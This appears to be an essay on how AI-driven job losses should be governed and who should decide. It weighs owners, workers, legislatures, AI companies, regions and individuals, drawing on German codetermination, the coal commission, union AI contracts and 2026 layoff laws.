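These policies all try to replace something after people have lost it. Daron Acemoglu, David Autor and Simon Johnson argued in 2026 that governments should instead encourage companies to build AI that makes workers' skills more valuable, such as a system that helps nurses diagnose conditions that only doctors could recognise before. The three economists had earlier proposed taxing firms no more heavily for employing people than for buying machines, and funding research on tools that complement workers.

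Both views can support this. The nurse would have a more interesting job and help more patients. She would also be harder to replace, so she could ask for better pay or go on strike with some hope of success. Nobody would have to decide how she ought to spend her time, and her income wouldn't depend on a yearly vote.

A tool that helps a worker may later replace her. Suppose a machine's diagnoses are worth 9 to a patient, and a nurse using the machine produces diagnoses worth 11. She adds 2, and a hospital may well pay for that. If the next machine produces diagnoses worth 12 on its own, and the nurse can't improve them, she adds nothing. Something like this happened in chess. For some years, people working with computers could beat the best programs playing alone, but now they add little or nothing.

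If AI became able to do most tasks better without human help, governments could keep people in these jobs only by subsidising them or banning the machines. The nurse would then be much like the translator with no readers, except that patients would also receive worse diagnoses than AI could give them. She might still be worth employing for her company and kindness, but giving her a tool that improved her diagnoses would no longer protect her job.

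Steering AI therefore helps most while machines still need people, which is also when workers have the most power to demand it. Companies may not do it on their own, because a firm that replaces a worker saves her whole wage but doesn't bear the harm to her or to the public's bargaining power. How long steering would work depends on how quickly AI improves, which no government controls alone.

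## Who should decide how the change is managed

Somebody has to choose between a basic income, a job guarantee, shorter hours and slower automation. The meaning view and the agency view differ on what qualifies someone to make that choice.

On the meaning view, the best person to decide is whoever is most likely to leave displaced people with something worth doing, whether that is a minister, a union leader or a company director. On the agency view, it matters who decides even when the result is the same. Suppose the translator's employer moves her to a teaching post without asking her, and she comes to love it. On the meaning view she has nothing to complain about, but on the agency view she has lost something because her employer decided how she would spend her days, although a good enough post might make up for it.

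The two views agree more often than this suggests. Martela and colleagues found that people who feel their choices are their own tend to find more meaning in life, so an employer who cared only about his staff's sense of purpose would still have a reason to consult them. But he could stop if consulting them made no difference to how they felt. Within the agency view, a person's control over her own life can also conflict with everyone's say in how society is run. A referendum on automation would give the translator a vote, but it might result in a policy she voted against.

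### Six claims to decide

#### Owners and managers

Defenders of owners' control argue that a firm that buys translation software is spending its own money on its own business, and that its translators agreed to work for a wage and never had a right to run the company. They also argue that shareholder control gives firms the right incentives to grow, and that workers don't need a vote because competition between employers protects them. The Economic Policy Institute's *Codetermination and power in the workplace* traces this economic argument to Milton Friedman.

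The US Supreme Court largely sided with owners in 1981. A maintenance company had ended its contract with a nursing home and dismissed the people who cleaned there. The court held that the company had to bargain with their union about the effects, such as severance pay, but not about the decision to end the contract. The Chamber of Commerce had argued that bargaining over such decisions was "unlikely to be useful, but likely to be obstructive or destructive".

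The economic argument is weakest when job loss is widespread. A translator can leave a bad employer if other firms want translators, but AI may lead all those firms to stop hiring at once. The argument from property doesn't depend on competition, but it doesn't show how much an owner may decide alone. Governments already forbid owners to lock fire exits, and they could require owners to consult workers before automating their jobs.

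#### Affected workers

Workers have the most to lose, and they know things about their jobs that managers don't. A translator, for example, might know which kinds of contract machine translation gets dangerously wrong. Brown Political Review's *Out of Office* argues that leaving workers out leads to worse decisions and more avoidable disruption.

But people other than current workers also have a stake. If radiologists vetoed a machine that found more tumours, their patients would be worse off. Young people looking for a first job may lose out too. *Codetermination and power in the workplace* warns that strong forms of worker representation may protect existing staff at the expense of people who don't yet work there.

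#### Voters and legislatures

Only a legislature can raise taxes to fund a basic income or set rules for firms that have not signed a union contract. In a democracy, all adult citizens, including patients, pensioners and people who have never had a job, have an equal vote in choosing its members.

Equal votes do little to protect a small group with a lot to lose. Millions of readers might welcome cheaper books translated by AI, and translators are far too few to outvote them. Even a legislature that represented everyone fairly could sacrifice the translators' interests, and actual legislatures hear more from organised groups than from everyone else.

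#### AI companies

The companies that build AI systems see what those systems can do before anyone else, and can act faster than a parliament. Some of their leaders have also given the loudest warnings. Brookings' *Getting to all-of-the-above* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, expects a large disruption of "most existing jobs" within a few years. Governments and think tanks already ask such companies for advice. SCSP's *Preliminary Findings Task Force Report* (2026), from a group studying how AI will reshape work, lists OpenAI's head of policy for the United States and Canada alongside a former US commerce secretary.

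AI companies should have to share what they know about their systems, but that knowledge is a weak reason to let them decide how the change is managed. A drug company knows more about its new drug than anyone else, but governments make it hand over the trial results and then decide whether it may sell the drug. AI companies also earn more when their systems do more of the work. And knowing what a model can do doesn't help them judge what a redundant lorry driver would find worth doing.

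#### Towns and regions

Job losses often fall heavily on particular places. Brookings points out that the damage from the decline of manufacturing was concentrated in the regions that had relied on it most. Local people also know what needs doing. For example, the job guarantee in Gramatneusiedl could offer an unemployed man with several degrees a post documenting the town's history, which an official in Vienna would probably not have thought of.

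The towns with the most displaced workers would have the least tax revenue to help them. Towns also compete for employers, so one that taxed automation might lose firms to its neighbours. Local control works best when the national government provides the money, which also gives the national government some control.

#### Individuals choosing for themselves

Many campaigners say that people should be able to decide what to do with their own lives. The evidence from retired people supports this claim, since those who chose to stop working did much better than those who had to. An individual also knows her own aims better than any committee does.

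People can choose only among options that others have created. A translator can choose between a payment and a teaching post only if somebody offers her both, and she can't decide whether publishers will still buy human translations, because that depends on thousands of firms and millions of readers. It therefore makes sense to let individuals make the final choice, but somebody else has to decide which options they get.

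### Whether everyone affected should have a say

Most of these claims are based on the idea that people should have a say in decisions that affect them. Political theorists call this the all-affected principle, and Robert Dahl thought it was probably the best general principle for deciding whom to include. The principle explains why it seems wrong for a board to close a factory without hearing from its workers.

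Robert Nozick gave a well-known counterexample to the idea that everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it. Four men propose to the same woman, and her decision will deeply affect all of them, but none of them should get a vote on whom she marries. Some decisions belong to one person however much they affect others. An owner would say that buying a machine is one of them, but choosing whom to marry seems much more personal than a decision about a company with 500 staff.

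It is also hard to say who is affected. If an American bank replaces its call centre in Manila with AI, the staff lose their jobs, and the people who sell them lunch may lose theirs too. None of them can vote in American elections. The theorist Robert Goodin saw a deeper problem in that who is affected depends on what the group decides, so nobody can list the voters until after the vote. He concluded that, strictly applied, the principle would give nearly everyone in the world a say in nearly everything.

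Some philosophers suggest giving people influence in proportion to what they have at stake. Suppose a publisher could save each of its 300,000 readers £5 a year by replacing 40 translators who each earn £30,000 a year.

40 × £30,000 = £1.2 million lost, and 300,000 × £5 = £1.5 million saved

The readers win whether the publisher counts the people affected or the money at stake. Anyone who thinks the translators should win has to believe that the harm of losing a livelihood outweighs many small savings. That is a judgment about fairness, which can't be settled by listing the people affected. The principle seems more useful for deciding whom to hear than for deciding how to count their votes.

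### Exit and voice

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman described two things people can do when an organisation treats them badly. They can leave, which he called exit, or stay and try to change it, which he called voice.

Making it easier to leave can weaken the voice of those who stay. Hirschman noticed that Nigeria's railways stayed bad despite competition from lorries, because the customers most likely to complain had switched. Similarly, if the translator's firm offers generous payments for leaving, its most confident translators may take them, which would make it harder for the others to object to the next round of cuts.

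Being able to leave a job can also give workers more say in it, because a manager listens more carefully to someone who might go. The Economic Policy Institute's *A worker-centered approach to policy in the era of AI* recommends making collective bargaining easier and giving more help to workers who want to find better jobs. This is sensible while employers need people. Once they don't, workers would need a legal right to a say, because they would have little else to bargain with.

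### Whether a collective say gives individuals control

Suppose that 101 translators vote on their employer's plan to replace them with AI in return for a payoff. One translator's vote decides the matter only if the other 100 split evenly. If each of them is equally likely to vote either way, the chance of this is

C(100, 50) / 2¹⁰⁰ ≈ 8%

If each of the others has a 60% chance of voting yes, the chance that one translator's vote decides the result falls to about 1%. A translator who votes no and loses has taken part in the decision, but she has not chosen to leave, any more than if her manager had dismissed her. The studies of retired people compare those who chose to retire with those who did not, so they give no reason to think that a vote by her colleagues would protect her well-being.

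Union members often leave the decision to others. In June 2026, American film and television actors approved a four-year contract that their union's leaders say protects them against AI-generated performers. About 19% of eligible members voted (Dalton, 2026, *Actors' union approves 4-year contract with studios and streamers*), and 91.42% of the votes were in favour (SAG-AFTRA, 2026, *Summer 2026*, the union's magazine), so roughly one eligible member in six voted for the contract. Those who didn't vote may have been content with it, or may have thought their votes would make no difference.

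A collective say can also help people who lose the vote. Psychologists who study fairness, such as Tom Tyler, have found that people accept unwelcome decisions more readily when someone has listened to them first, so the outvoted translator might feel much better about the result. This is less reassuring if what matters is agency, since a manager could consult people just to make them accept what he had already decided.

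The best answer to the problem of the outvoted worker is that a group can bargain for individual choices. Ramamurti observes in *Empowering American Workers in the Age of AI* that workers want different things from AI. Some would take a four-day week rather than more money, and others would accept AI without anything in return because it removes the dull parts of the job. A union that won each member a choice between shorter hours, retraining and a payout would give her far more control than one that won the same deal for everybody, though she would still have no choice about whether AI was introduced.

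### Works councils and board seats in Germany

German workers have had a legal right to take part in running companies for more than seventy years, under a system called codetermination. Staff can elect a works council, which has rights over matters such as working hours, safety and changes in staffing. In companies with 501 to 2,000 employees, they also elect a third of the supervisory board, which appoints the executives and often has to approve large investments. In companies with more than 2,000 employees they elect half, but the chair, usually a shareholders' representative, can break a tie.

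German workers got these rights because their labour movement was strong, and they got less than they asked for. Works councils date from the upheaval after the First World War, when employers feared a revolution. When parliament passed a law on them in 1920, 100,000 people protested outside because they thought it was too weak. After the Second World War, coal and steel workers gained half the seats on their companies' boards, with support from the British occupiers, and unions spent decades trying to win the same for workers in other industries.

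For automation, the works council matters more than the board. If an employer plans large job cuts, the council can insist on a social plan, which typically includes severance pay, but cannot forbid the cuts. This resembles the American court's distinction between a decision and its effects. British Columbia has a similar rule for unionised workplaces. Employers planning certain changes must notify the union and work with it on a plan to soften the effects, according to the BC Labour Relations Board's *Labour adjustment plans*. In each case, the process includes the employer and existing staff but not job applicants, customers or the town.

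#### What board seats change

*Labor in the Boardroom* (Jäger, Schoefer and Heining, 2020) measured the effect of giving workers board seats by comparing German companies founded just before and just after a change in the law. Until August 1994, even small stock corporations had to give workers a third of the seats. The change exempted new corporations unless they grew beyond 500 employees, but existing ones still had to comply.

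Wages were about the same. The estimates ranged from 0.4% to 2.3% higher in companies with worker representatives, too little to distinguish from no effect, and the researchers could rule out a rise of more than 4% in their main comparisons. These companies also had more capital, although critics of shared control had predicted that owners would invest less because workers with power over a company could take the profits from any new machine. Each worker produced 2% to 8% more. A summary of the 2021 version of *Labor in the Boardroom* puts the long-term difference in capital at 40% to 50%, which is surprisingly large given how little else changed.

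This weakens the owners' claim that worker representatives do economic harm, but it is weaker evidence of what would happen if workers had real power. Jäger, Noy and Schoefer (2022), in *What Does Codetermination Do?*, conclude that the laws give workers little authority, and add that countries with such laws already had much informal consultation and often strong unions. Most board votes are unanimous, and worker representatives often defer to the shareholders. If worker representatives with a third of the board seats can't raise wages, they probably can't stop automation either.

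In 1991, at the start of a deep recession, Finland introduced worker representatives in companies with at least 150 employees. In *Voice at Work*, Harju, Jäger and Schoefer (2025) found that productivity rose and companies dismissed fewer people, but workers were no less likely to quit. If the representatives had made jobs much better, fewer people would probably have quit. Interviews and surveys in an earlier version of the paper suggest that representation helped managers and workers share information but did little to increase workers' power.

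Reducing dismissals is still worthwhile. In downturns, worker representatives sometimes agree to cuts in pay or hours that save jobs. This works well when the lost orders will come back, but if the employer had found a cheaper machine to do the work, the cuts would only delay the job losses.

### The German coal commission

In 2018 the German government asked a commission to decide how the country should stop burning coal. Its 28 voting members came from industry, unions, environmental groups, universities and the mining regions. Three members of parliament attended without a vote. In January 2019 the commission recommended closing the last coal plant by 2038, spending €40 billion on the mining regions, compensating the plants' owners and ruling out compulsory redundancies.

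The commission voted 27 to 1. The one member who voted against represented villages in Lusatia that stood in the way of a mine. Like an outvoted worker, she took part in the decision and lost. People in other countries who would suffer from the emissions had no seat, and neither did the children who would live with the result longest. Parliament made the final decision, and several former commission members complained that the government's draft law broke the compromise.

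The commission is the closest existing model for managing the end of an occupation by agreement, and workers did well out of it, but it was expensive. About 20,000 people worked directly in mining and burning lignite, the brown coal at the centre of the dispute, so the regional money came to about €2 million for each of their jobs. If AI displaced 5 million Germans, spending the same amount per job would cost €10 trillion, more than twice what the country produces in a year. Coal workers also knew the end date twenty years ahead and could plan for it, which workers exposed to AI may not be able to do.

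### The Hollywood writers and the dockworkers

American film and television writers struck for 148 days in 2023 before reaching an agreement with the studios. Only the writers' union and the studios' association negotiated it. Camera operators, drivers and caterers lost months of pay during the strike but had no say in when it ended. Under the contract, a studio must tell a writer if material it gives her came from AI. She may use AI if the studio agrees, but the studio can't require her to. The contract also set a minimum number of writers for many television shows.

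The rule about using AI is an example of a group winning a choice for each of its members. A writer who hates the software can refuse it without losing the job, and one who likes it can ask to use it. But the rule helps only people a studio has hired, so it doesn't help a young writer who can't get a first contract.

Dockworkers on the American east and Gulf coasts went on strike for three days in October 2024, reached a deal on automation the following January, and ratified the six-year contract in February 2025. Their union negotiated with an association of shipping lines and port operators, and Donald Trump, then president-elect, publicly supported the union. Retailers, exporters and lorry drivers who depend on the ports took no part in the talks. The contract bans fully automated equipment. Employers may bring in semi-automated cranes but, according to press accounts, must hire at least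 one more worker for each crane they add.

This arrangement protects the number of jobs more than the choices of the people in them, since a dockworker can't refuse to work beside the new crane. It also keeps the union necessary, which may be worth more to its members than any single promise. Few other workers have the leverage to copy it. When dockworkers stop work, cargo stops moving and customers notice within days.

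### Laws and union deals on AI layoffs in 2026

California's SB 951, which the governor signed in September 2026, covers mass layoffs that AI has wholly or substantially caused. Employers already have to give 60 days' notice of mass layoffs, and once the law takes effect, they will also have to state which parts of people's jobs AI will take over. The state's union federation sponsored the bill and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed it because of the cost and possible penalties, according to Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026). A companion law, SB 947, stops employers from relying only on software to dismiss someone.

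Earlier drafts of the California Legislature's *SB 951* (2026) required 90 days' notice. They also gave displaced staff in companies with more than 100 workers the first chance to bid for other jobs there, and required employers to tell the state when AI led them to stop hiring. The bill that passed included none of these provisions. Dropping the hiring notice may matter most, because in the payroll data the gap among young workers in exposed jobs comes mainly from employers no longer hiring them. No union or employers' association spoke for those young people.

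Advance notice gives workers time to plan but no power over the decision. That time may be very valuable, as it was to the temporarily laid-off engineers Fryer and McKenna studied. Notice also depends on employers being honest. New York began asking employers in 2025 whether AI had played a part in their layoffs, and *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (Giella, 2026) reports that no employer has cited it in a notice. Nationally, employers publicly blamed AI for 142,393 job cuts in 2026 through November, about 21% of the total. Either AI has caused hardly any large layoffs in New York, or companies find it easier to mention AI to investors than to the state.

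Union contracts can go further for the people they cover. AFT (2026), a teachers' union, describes a deal that bars Eastern Illinois University from cutting union jobs through layoffs "as a direct result" of using generative AI. The university and the union agreed to it without students or non-union staff. The wording still allows the university not to replace people who retire, and it may be hard to prove that AI directly caused a layoff.

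The smallest of these deals covers seven staff at Solid State Books in Washington, who won a clause that lets AI help them but not replace them, according to the Labor Heritage Foundation's *Book Workers Ratify New Contract With Artificial Intelligence Protection Clause* (2026). In a group of seven, each vote counts for a lot, and their shop steward said the union made him feel "empowered as a worker". But staff at the national union supplied the wording. The clause also can't protect their jobs if customers switch to a competitor that uses AI for everything.

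Other employers have offered workers a say but no guarantee, or have resisted both. MIT Sloan's *What employers can learn from Kaiser Permanente's AI labor deal* (2026) describes an agreement between an American healthcare company and an alliance of unions to include workers' views in decisions about AI. Canadian HR Reporter's *Ontario public sector unions push for AI protections at bargaining table* (2026) reports that public-sector unions in Ontario have been asking for AI terms in their contracts, but that an arbitration ruling shows employers are resisting.

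### Who would decide under the 2026 proposals

Brookings sorts policies into four groups according to what they are for. Sorting them by who would decide gives a different picture.

| Type of policy | Example | Who would decide | What the worker could still choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brakes, which buy time | Illinois's ban on replacing community college teachers with AI | Legislators, or a union and an employer | Whether to stay in the job |
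| Steers, which change incentives | Taxing companies that replace people | Legislators set the tax, employers respond | Which of the remaining jobs to apply for |
| Buffers, which soften losses | Wage insurance or better unemployment benefits | Legislators set the amounts, officials apply the rules | How to use the money, within the rules |
| Shifts, which change the role of work | A shorter working week or a public wealth fund | Legislators, and voters at later elections | How to spend free time or extra income |

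Legislators appear in every row. Brookings also wants more workers in unions and more contracts that govern automation. But it reports that just under 6% of private-sector workers in the United States belong to a union, and that the jobs most exposed to AI are the least unionised. Most of these workers therefore have no one to negotiate for them. The Center for American Progress' *Sectoral Bargaining Is Key to Protecting Workers During AI Transition* (2026) proposes bargaining for whole industries. This could cover a translator whose firm has no union, though she would have even less influence over the result than in a vote of 101 colleagues.

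Some proposals stop short of bargaining. *Workers must have a seat at the AI bargaining table* (Hoffman, Kinder and Puentes, 2025), a discussion with the head of a global union federation, includes demands for notice, consultation and information. An employer could meet all three without changing its plans.

Others leave the pace of automation out of politics. Third Way's *AI Disruption Plan* argues that policymakers can't stop technological change and should prepare people for it. Equitable Growth's *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation* (2026) argues that uncertainty about how many jobs AI will take doesn't excuse legislators from helping workers now. That is right, but if governments only prepare people for automation, employers and AI companies will decide how it happens.

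The AI companies have mostly proposed ways to share the money. Brookings reports that Anthropic's framework includes wage insurance and a capital account for every American, and that OpenAI has discussed a fund that would give the public a stake in AI companies but has not endorsed a specific plan. Amodei hopes that companies can be persuaded to use AI to do more with the same staff, but he leaves the choice to them. Capital accounts and wage insurance would give citizens money, but of these proposals only a public fund that voted its shares might give them a say in how fast their jobs disappeared.

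New York's governor has appointed a FutureWorks Commission of business leaders, labour leaders and policy experts to recommend how the state should protect workers. Brookings wants other states to copy it. The commission, as described, has no obvious place for people who have already lost their jobs or have never found one. A 23-year-old whom no software firm will hire has no employer to bargain with, no union and no layoff notice. Unless such commissions include people like her, she can influence how the change is managed only by voting.
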